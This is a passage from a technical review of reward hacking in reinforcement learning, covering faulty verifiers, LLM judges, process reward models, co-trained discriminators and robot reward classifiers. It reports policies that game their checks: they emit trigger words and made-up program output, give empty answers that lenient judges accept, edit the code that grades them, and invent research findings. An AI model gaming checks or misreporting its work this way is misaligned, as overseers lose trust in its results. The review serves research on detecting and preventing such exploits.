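The data impose a limit of their own. With $M$ comparisons, a reward model has information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. Ignoring constants, the gain is therefore at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

Moving further from the starting policy stops helping once the distance from it, $K$, passes roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. More data raises this limit very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6 and the largest possible gain by only about 25%.

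Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They used best-of-n sampling and directly reweighted the starting model's answers instead of using reinforcement learning, so the exact limit may differ for a policy trained with PPO or GRPO. The formula predicts where improvement stops, but not how far the true reward falls afterwards.

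### Random and exploitable errors

A reward model can score states far from its training data much too highly. A policy that finds such a state can return to it repeatedly, making the true reward fall. Roboticists described this kind of error before it became a concern for language models. Xu and Denil (2019) called it a *reward delusion* in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the distinction between random and systematic errors. A *random* error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so its rate stays constant during training and the policy cannot cause it. A *systematic* error depends on a property of the question or answer, such as a word or a format. The policy can learn to produce that property, which changes the error rate.

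The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker supplied the true reward, and the researchers added chosen errors to the reward used in training. The table shows pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, for two models trained for 500 steps.

| Error added to the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
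| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors cost the smaller model at most 3.4 points, even when half of all wrong answers passed. The larger model lost 13.5 points in the worst case, so random errors can do harm within a fixed number of steps. Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the reward rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

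Systematic false positives were much worse. When near misses counted as correct, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. GRPO then had few differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stalled.

Rewarding a trigger word can change how a policy tries to solve a problem. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and mostly went on to calculate properly. With "python", they began writing programs they couldn't run and made up the output. Every one of these answers passed, so training reinforced the made-up output as strongly as a correct calculation. Repeating the main experiments with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model produced the same patterns.

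### Why some triggers spread

A trigger is more likely to take over if it starts out common and earns more than the policy's other answers. Suppose a share $f$ of the policy's answers contain the trigger, and a single logit controls this share. The average policy-gradient update to that logit, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, is

$$f \cdot A, \qquad A = \text{average reward with the trigger} - \text{average reward overall}$$

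If the average reward is 0.2 and the trigger always earns 1, the trigger's advantage is $A = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The update is 0.08 for a trigger found in 10% of answers and 0.0008 for one found in 0.1%. The policy is also learning to answer correctly, which raises the average reward and shrinks $A$, so a rare trigger may never become common.

This also helps explain what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked only 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect reward. A wrong answer with the trigger then earns 0.5 on average, which is more than the policy's other answers earn at 20% accuracy but less than they earn once more than half of them are right. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not end in collapse. The Qwen model began to collapse and then recovered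 after about step 100. It could recover because a correct answer still earned more than the trigger did, which is not true when the trigger always works.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) state that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's advantage times its starting frequency. This matches the formula above as a rule for how fast a trigger spreads. But the advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured, called *conditional advantage*, comes from the *true* reward. It shows whether answers that contain the trigger tend to be better or worse than the policy's other answers, and the trigger's reliability does not affect it.

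They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | True advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Whether a phrase was associated with good or bad answers mattered more to the damage than the product of the two middle columns. "Reason step by", a common phrase associated with bad answers, led to collapse, with the policy repeating its instructions instead of answering. Accuracy fell much less with "to the result", although that phrase has the largest product. Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau, because the policy kept calculating as it used them. "Let me verify" was rarer and associated with bad answers,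 so it faded as the policy learned to calculate. All the phrases started at frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that are very rare at first.

An error rate measured before training can't capture any of this. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, which lowered the initial false-positive rate and raised Youden's $J$. But the policy ended up worse than when near misses on both sides passed, probably because the one-sided reward taught it to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

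How far a policy exploits a mistake in the reward also depends on how many prompts the mistake works on. In the single-digit multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, the number of problems on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the odds towards that answer. The false-positive rate explained 12%. Two fixes to the checker that removed equally many errors left the policy's true accuracy up to 38 points apart. A designer with limited time should therefore first fix the mistakes that the reward model makes on many prompts.

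### Judges and other trained verifiers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, while Gupta and Joshi found that verifiers based on language models tend to err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model checking the same kind of answers had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although that test used artificially corrupted answers.

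Many judges accept answers that are empty or that consist of a stock phrase announcing a solution, so policies can often find an output that a lenient judge reliably accepts. In one training run covered by the survey, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

Better accuracy on a test set doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting a learned reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a rule-based checker first, then had a language model re-examine the answers it rejected. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second check raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned this model. On a fixed set of difficult answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68%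 to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

The improved verifier was worse as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to give near-empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The training reward jumped while GPT-4o's score fell steeply. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%.

A 3-billion-parameter verifier called xVerify was much more robust, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. xVerify is *discriminative*, meaning it gives its verdict directly, while the fine-tuned verifier was *generative* and wrote out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict, and that training on yes-or-no verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text. When they tried six kinds of deliberately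 misleading answer, the fine-tuned verifier accepted between 11% and 35% of each kind, and xVerify accepted at most 1.1%.

This is good evidence for xVerify but weaker evidence for discriminative verifiers in general, because the two verifiers also differed in size and training data, and both could compare the policy's answer with a known correct one. Without an answer key, giving a direct verdict has not been enough to prevent hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* hacked judges of every size that scored answers without reasoning first.

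In that study, policies trained against judges that did reason first learned instead to produce answers that also fooled the withheld gold-standard judge. One policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark scored by a judge. A withheld judge can therefore miss reward hacking if it shares the training judge's weaknesses.

A training run can go well although the verifier has flaws. Even before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted 5% to 26% of misleading answers, depending on the kind, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier.

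Preference reward models have similar weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs containing a genuine answer and one designed to exploit the reward model. Depending on the model, the genuine answer scored higher in an average of 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were better, but their models had the same architecture and were trained on the same labels, and size is a much poorer guide when choosing between models with different training.

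### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which gives the policy more detailed feedback than a single score for the final answer. To use it as an outcome reward, engineers reduce the step scores to one number, such as the last score, the lowest score or the product of all the scores.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only learned rewards. The policy's reward rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while its accuracy stayed below 4%. About 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the answers, so that share came from style.

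The policy's exploit depended on how the reward model scored an answer. When the reward was the last step's score, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. When the reward was the lowest score of any step, it avoided errors by writing very little of substance. Using the lowest score may explain the short answers, because each added step is another chance of a low score. If each step has an independent 5% chance of getting a low score, a three-step answer avoids low scores 86% of the time and a ten-step answer only 60% of the time.

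AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without any real progress, but not that training destroyed an existing ability. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, provide evidence of that. They trained policies on the product of the step scores and compared them with policies trained on an answer check. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

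| Policy size | Trained on answer check | Trained on process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| 7B | 92.3% | 92.0% |

Training on the process reward made the smaller policy collapse but did almost no harm to the larger one. On a set of hard problems, the process reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed.

Agrawal and colleagues also scored the policies with a process reward model that had not been used in training. The policy trained on the process reward averaged 0.51 on the reward model it was trained on and 0.03 on the other one. A policy trained mainly on the answer check averaged 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two models. A large drop under a second reward model is therefore a useful warning sign of exploitation when no true reward is available, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

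### Programmed rewards

Policies also hack rewards that contain no trained model. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models had to find a general rule that explained a set of examples. The checker tested only whether the rule labeled each example correctly. Some models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run with this checker, the programmed reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps.

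In coding tasks, a policy can exploit the reward more directly if it can edit the code that grades it. In one study in the survey, two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In another, the small model Phi-4-mini eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

But flawed tests don't always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accepted some wrong programs by accident, rather than because researchers had added errors on purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The false positives also did not become more common over 800 training steps, probably because each flawed test accepted different wrong programs. The policy therefore had no single trick to learn that would work on every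 problem, as editing the grading code does.

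## Does retraining the discriminator alongside the policy prevent exploitation?

In most of the runs described so far, the reward stayed fixed while the policy changed, so an exploit kept working once the policy had found it. *Co-training* retrains the discriminator on the policy's new outputs throughout training. This can stop an exploit from earning reward, but only after the policy has started using it, and only if the exploit makes the outputs look different from the discriminator's good examples.

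### How a fixed discriminator decays

As a policy trains, its outputs move away from the examples a fixed discriminator learned from. Some of the new outputs exploit the discriminator's mistakes. Others are better attempts whose remaining errors are harder to spot.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder those errors are to spot. They had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Weak models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

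The judges accepted most correct solutions from both models. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of correct solutions from each, its Youden's $J$ would be 0.63 on the weak model's work and 0.12 on the strong model's. Training on its verdicts would still favor correct solutions, but the signal would be much weaker for the strong model.

This experiment compared different models and did not follow one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi cite it as their main evidence that verifiers decay and note that direct measurements during reinforcement learning are scarce, though their survey includes some. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) found that a process reward model trained in advance lost accuracy as the policy learned. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly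 marked as met during training, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

### One round of co-training

A round of adversarial co-training has four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers.
2. The current discriminator scores them, and the policy trains on the scores.
3. The same answers become negative examples for the discriminator, alongside a similar number of references.
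4. The discriminator trains on this mixture, and the next round begins.

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 2% of the references, and the discriminator scores answers only on whether they contain it. The scores in this table come from the earlier formula for a perfect discriminator, $p_{\text{ref}}/(p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{policy}})$, and the policy's reactions are invented. Answers without the phrase score about 0.5.

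| Round | Phrase's share of the discriminator's latest negatives | Phrase's score | Phrase's share after the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.17 | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.67 | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.33 | 2% |

In the first round, a phrase earns a high reward and the policy overuses it. Retraining the discriminator with those answers as negatives lowers the phrase's score to 0.17, so the policy learns to avoid it. Eventually the policy uses the phrase about as often as it appears in the references. If the phrase never appeared in the references, its score would fall to zero.

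The policy overshoots in both directions because the discriminator always reacts one round late. Bou and colleagues saw this kind of oscillation when they trained policies to write scientific abstracts, with reward and discriminator accuracy following a sawtooth pattern. Reward rose when a new feature fooled the discriminator, then fell once the discriminator learned to recognise it. In their experiment on grant abstracts, the policy went on using some features after they had stopped fooling the discriminator.

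Retraining a judge only once leaves it open to new exploits. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Retraining prevented all eight training collapses that the original judge's false positives had caused. But a new search found strings that made the retrained judges accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

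### A frozen judge and a co-trained judge

Bou and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a plausible research abstract without telling it which field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were medical or biomedical, and the policy could learn this only from its reward.

In one run, the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, used as described earlier and never retrained. Its prompt stated that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily for 2,000 steps, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording and numbers varied, but they followed the same template. They also missed the target field, because the evaluation counted environmental toxicology as outside biomedicine. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 did not prevent the collapse.

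In the other run, the judge was Qwen3-14B, trained alongside the policy. Nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity, measured by the distance between their embeddings, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

A frozen discriminator's score for an abstract doesn't depend on how many similar abstracts the policy has written, so if one oyster abstract passes, a thousand like it will too. A discriminator retrained alongside the policy is trained on those abstracts as negatives. If they make up 98% of the negatives and almost none of the references, an optimal discriminator scores them near zero.

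The earlier example of making 24 from 2, 3 and 4 shows the same effect with correct answers. The discriminator gave 4 × 3 × 2 the highest score, 0.75. If the discriminator were frozen, the policy could maximize its reward by always giving that expression. A perfect discriminator retrained against that policy would lower the expression's score to 0.23 and raise the score of 2 × 3 × 4, which the policy no longer gave, to 1.

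The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of co-training, because the judges were different models with different tasks. Haiku compared two abstracts and gave a yes-or-no reward, while the Qwen judge took one abstract at a time and gave a probability. The Qwen judge also trained on the reference abstracts, whereas Haiku was given only one of them per comparison. Some differences favoured Haiku, such as being given the field. A cleaner test would train the Qwen judge on the references and the starting policy's abstracts, then freeze it.

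### When the discriminator becomes too strong

Retraining can also make the discriminator so accurate that it scores every policy output near zero, so the reward barely differs between outputs that are almost good enough and outputs that are far off.

According to Xu and Denil, a discriminator that reads camera images is likely to rely on irrelevant differences, such as lighting, as the robot gets better at its task. The robot's successful attempts look more and more like the demonstrations, but the discriminator is still trained to separate the two. In a simulated lifting task, GAIL's discriminator memorised its training demonstrations instead of learning to recognise success. It kept accepting those demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones from the same expert.

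Their remedy, *positive-unlabelled* learning, treats the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. It uses the subtraction described earlier for hidden successes in a fixed dataset, but applies it while the policy trains:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

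Here $\eta$ is the assumed share of successes among the policy's attempts. The difference inside the maximum estimates the loss on failures. A real loss can't be negative, so the maximum stops the network from lowering its loss by pushing the estimate below zero. (Xu and Denil's version allows some slack below zero.)

Suppose that half of the policy's attempts succeed and $\eta$ is 0.5. One discriminator memorises the demonstrations and rejects everything the policy does. Another accepts every success, from either source, and rejects every failure. The ordinary loss strongly favours the first, because it counts every accepted policy success as a mistake. Under the new loss, the first discriminator's estimate is negative and the maximum raises it to zero, while the second's estimate is zero because its two terms cancel. Both have a loss near zero, so finding irrelevant differences between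 the demonstrations and the policy's attempts no longer lowers the loss.

Once more than half of the attempts succeed, the terms stop cancelling and the old incentive returns. $\eta$ should therefore rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. On the lifting task, $\eta = 0.5$ worked best. Lower values made the discriminator reject everything, and higher values made it accept everything.

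With this loss, the lifting policy came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than with GAIL, even when GAIL's discriminator was trained on randomly altered images to discourage memorisation. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, training with this loss far outperformed GAIL but did not reach the best possible performance. All the methods did well on a simple walking task.

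Xu and Denil also used the loss to protect a fixed reward model. A second model learned to recognise states like those in the reward model's training data, and any state it scored at 0.5 or below earned no reward. In the stacking task, a policy without this protection learned to block the camera's view of the objects, and the reward model wrongly gave these states high scores. The second model detected them as unfamiliar. Retraining therefore served only to identify where the fixed reward model's scores were unreliable.

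Weakening an overly accurate discriminator does not always help. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to put an object on a plate in simulation. Their discriminator compared the policy's movements with recordings of a better policy. In an early run, the discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, and the policy's success rate stayed at about 25%. Training the discriminator less lowered its accuracy to between 70% and 80%, but the success rate was still about 26%. A later run with a higher policy learning rate (0.00005 instead of 0.000002) reached 68.8% success. The runs differed in other ways too, but they suggest that the policy had been learning too slowly to benefit from any discriminator.

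### Slowing and smoothing the discriminator

Researchers use several techniques to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead or changing too abruptly.

| Technique | Setting | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gate | Skip updates while average accuracy is above 75% (90% for multiplication), for at most 50 steps in a row (20 for multiplication) | Bou and colleagues |
| Replay of old outputs | A third of each batch, drawn from the last 500 batches | Bou and colleagues |
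| Replay of old outputs | The last four batches | Zhu and Wang |
| Averaged reward weights | Move 0.5% of the way to the new weights at each update | Bou and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0 | Zhu and Wang |

An *accuracy gate* pauses updates to the discriminator while its accuracy is above a threshold, so that the policy can catch up. For a question with one right answer, a perfect discriminator's only errors are labeling the policy's correct answers as references. With equal numbers of references and policy answers, its accuracy is $1 - a/2$, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy. A gate at 90% would therefore block most updates until the policy was right 20% of the time, and a gate at 75% until it was right half the time.

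While the gate is closed, the discriminator isn't updated, so the policy can exploit it. A widespread exploit reopens the gate by lowering the discriminator's accuracy, but a rare one may not. For example, if accuracy starts at 90%, an exploit has to reach 30% of the policy's outputs before accuracy falls to 75%. Bou and colleagues therefore also limit how many discriminator updates the gate can skip in a row.

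*Replay* mixes the policy's old outputs into the negatives so that the discriminator can still detect exploits the policy no longer uses. In the grant-abstract experiment, the judge's accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high while its accuracy on new ones rose and fell. But replay also means that the discriminator compares the references with a blend of old and new policies. Suppose 20% of the references mention a clinical trial, 5% of the old policy's outputs did, and a third of the negatives are old. The blend matches the references only when the current policy mentions trials 27.5% of the time, so the reward pushes the policy past 20% until the old outputs drop out of the buffer.

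*Averaged weights* require two copies of the judge. One trains normally, and the other supplies the reward while its weights move slowly toward those of the first. At 0.5% per update, the reward copy takes about 138 updates to move halfway to a new set of weights. This smooths the reward, but it also gives a new exploit more time to spread. Bou and colleagues used replay and averaging together in the grant-abstract run and did not test them separately. Performance in that run still fluctuated, though it recovered after each drop.

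*Label smoothing* keeps the discriminator from becoming too confident. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect discriminator outputs $0.1 + 0.8\,D^*$, where $D^*$ is its score without smoothing. This preserves the ranking of outputs but keeps the score between 0.1 and 0.9, so a logit reward stays within ±2.2.

### Regularisers compared across tasks

Other techniques restrict the discriminator network itself. A *gradient penalty* discourages scores that change sharply when the input changes slightly. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can amplify small differences. *Weight decay* shrinks the weights, and *dropout* randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

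The large study by Orsini and colleagues compared these methods on ten simulated control tasks. Spectral normalisation was best overall, and gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay did nearly as well. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it mattered more for controlling a humanoid and for tasks with a robotic hand. Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled loss did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail.

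A slow learning rate can partly replace restrictions on the discriminator network. Orsini and colleagues found that without any such restriction, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. They also found that the discriminator did best with the largest possible store of old policy behaviour, which supports using replay.

Chirra and colleagues got very different results on three simplified video games. The table breaks down GAIL's averages from the earlier comparison by game, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

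| Regularisation | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Entropy bonus for the discriminator | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Weight decay was the best choice on Asterix and the worst on Space Invaders. Spectral normalisation, which did best overall in the larger study, was worst on two games and second worst on the third. The reward mapping also affected scores. With the mapping that Chirra and colleagues found by search, spectral normalisation scored 0.92 on Asterix instead of 0.22.

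One possible reason for the disagreement is that Chirra and colleagues copied the regularisers' settings from Orsini and colleagues, who had chosen them for simulated robots. Zhu and Wang also found no clear gain from a gradient penalty with a coefficient of 10. After they introduced the penalty at a checkpoint, the share of attempts that succeeded at some point rose from 68.8% to 69.1%, but the share still successful at the end fell from 46.5% to 41.0%.

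A regulariser therefore has to suit the task. Both comparisons used the environment reward to find out which regulariser worked, but a designer who needs a learned reward may not have an environment reward to check against.

### What co-training cannot correct

To prevent exploitation, retraining needs information from outside the policy. Some methods use the policy's own confidence in an answer as the reward, so the scorer changes as the policy trains. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2026), a policy exploited a frozen version of this reward after about 100 steps but did not exploit the updating version during the 150-step run. However, Gupta and Joshi report that the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. An updating scorer with no references or correct answers can become more confident in the policy's mistakes.

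Even with good references, the discriminator can learn only from its inputs. Zhu and Wang's discriminator received the robot's joint positions but not the object's position. In one test, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. Joint positions alone can't show whether the object is on the plate, so retraining on more of them wouldn't reliably teach the discriminator to penalise removing it.

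For written answers, the missing information is often whether a claim is true. In the grant-abstract experiment by Bou and colleagues, the policy was given only a title but learned to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do. One abstract on kidney injury reported that a new treatment had outperformed an existing drug candidate in mice. The policy had no such results, yet the abstract fooled all five language models used as outside judges and most of the human experts.

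More co-training would not stop the policy from inventing preliminary findings, because real abstracts also report them and the judge can't check whether the experiments took place. The reward would even penalise a policy that left them out. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the policy and the judge, which would let the judge compare an abstract's claims with the evidence.

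## How do learned and environment rewards compare in robotics and simulated control?

In a simulator, researchers can train one policy on the environment reward and another on a learned reward, then score both by the environment reward. On a real robot, a person usually has to judge each attempt, so these comparisons are smaller and rarer.

### Human preferences in 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared learned rewards with environment rewards on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They trained the reward model on choices between short clips, made either by people or by a program that always picked the clip with the higher environment reward.

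In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls or the player dies, which gives the policy a hint about the goal even without a reward. So Christiano and colleagues removed these endings or hid them from the policy.

On the robotics tasks, the learned reward nearly matched the environment reward with 700 comparisons, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the environment reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigned reward to any behaviour that usually led to high reward, so the policy received useful feedback earlier. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than synthetic ones because people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

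The Atari results were more mixed:

| Game | Learned reward compared with the environment reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close with synthetic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot, but never matched it |
| Enduro | Did better with human comparisons |

In the driving game Enduro, the policy has to overtake other cars, which it rarely managed by chance. People preferred clips that showed progress towards overtaking, so the policy could learn from partial success. The advantage over the game's own reward depended on the training algorithm, because a different algorithm trained on that reward did about as well. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result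 with human comparisons comes from a single run.

The reward model had to keep learning from new comparisons as the policy trained. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the preferences. The policies, trained without the games' own rewards, beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games and surpassed human performance in two. The paper also reported some reward hacking.

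### A co-trained classifier and a sparse true reward

Experiments with VICE, a 2018 method that trains a classifier to tell success examples from states the policy visits, test discriminators more directly. Fu and colleagues compared VICE with an offline classifier, trained once on success examples and states visited by a random policy, and with a true reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 everywhere else.

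In the maze task, a point had to reach a goal. In the ant task, the ant had to crawl to a spot three metres away, and in the pusher task, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better. These results are for the version of VICE that requires success at least once. With the version that requires success at every step, the three rewards ranked in the same order on each task.

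| Task | Success examples | Offline classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the offline classifier, Ant ended up farther from the goal than it started. A random policy probably never moved Ant very far, so the classifier had no examples of failure from most of the places a trained policy could reach.

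VICE did better than the true reward on the two harder tasks, Ant and pusher, and worse on the maze. The Ant result is uncertain because the true reward's standard deviation over the five runs was 1.55, larger than its average distance. The pusher result is clearer, with standard deviations of 0.01 for VICE and 0.03 for the true reward. VICE also did about as well on the pusher task as a hand-written reward based on the distances between the arm, the cylinder and the target. A robot with only camera images usually can't calculate such a reward.

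### How a graded score can beat a correct one

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else is accurate, but a policy learns nothing from it until an attempt succeeds. Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row and starts with a 50% chance of getting each one right. Only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so if each update uses 100 attempts, about nine updates in ten contain no success. A classifier whose score rises as the robot gets closer to the goal can score an attempt with six correct moves higher than one with two, so the policy can learn from every batch.

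The classifier provides this guidance because it is imperfect. A cylinder two centimetres from the target looks much like one on the target, so a neural network tends to give it an intermediate score. A perfect classifier would score every unfinished state 0, as the sparse true reward does, and so would provide no such guidance.

Another reason to regularise success classifiers is that a very accurate one can make the reward sparse, as Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) warn in *Self-Improving Robots*. One of their remedies is *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions. An equal blend of a success and a failure gets the label 0.5, which encourages the score to change gradually.

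Graded rewards may become less useful as the policy improves. In experiments with a simulated robot, *AtomicRL* (2026) found that graded rewards for progress sped up early learning, but rewards for completing subtasks gave better results overall. The suggested reason is that continual small rewards can draw a skilled policy towards short-term gains and away from finishing the task.

### Classifiers on real robots

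In the 2023 result that Stanford CS 224R cites, a robot arm hangs a cloth on a hook. Sharma and colleagues also tested three other tasks. For each one, they recorded 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it. One policy then practised the task while another practised undoing it, so a person had to reset the scene only about once an hour. Training took 10 to 30 hours per task.

| Task | Imitation | Reinforcement learning with the classifier |
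|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a peg | 4% | 52% |

The largest gain was on starting positions that the demonstrations did not cover. With practice, the policy also learned to retry after a failed grasp, while the imitation policy often continued as if it were holding the cloth. Sharma and colleagues chose a success classifier, which scores only the result, because GAIL would train the policy to match a person's control movements, and those may not suit a robot whose neural network takes time to respond.

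No policy on the real robot was trained on a true reward, so these figures don't show how much better a perfect reward would have been. Sharma and colleagues made that comparison on two simulated tasks, where the learned reward roughly matched the true one. However, training the policy to stay close to the demonstrated actions and replaying the demonstrations more often mattered more with the learned reward. With the true reward, these measures sometimes lowered final performance. Sharma and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the learned reward was noisier.

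The real-robot figures also come from the best of several saved versions of each policy. Choosing that version requires measuring true success, even though training does not.

### When the images change

In *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, Wang, Fang and Hager (2024) used a learned reward to adapt simulator-trained policies to a setting that looked different and provided no reward. While each policy trained on the simulator's true reward, a second network learned to predict that reward from images and actions. The researchers then froze this network and continued training the policy on its predictions in the new setting.

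In simulated tasks with distracting video backgrounds, fine-tuning raised the score from 303 to 860 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 377 to 560 for walking. It lowered the score for running from 171 to 154, probably because the predictions were too inaccurate. On a real robot arm that had to reach a red disc, success rose from 52% to 68% (from 13 to 17 of 25 trials), a difference that could be due to chance.

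Why would the reward model still work when the policy doesn't? Wang and colleagues found that much of its error in the new setting had a simple form:

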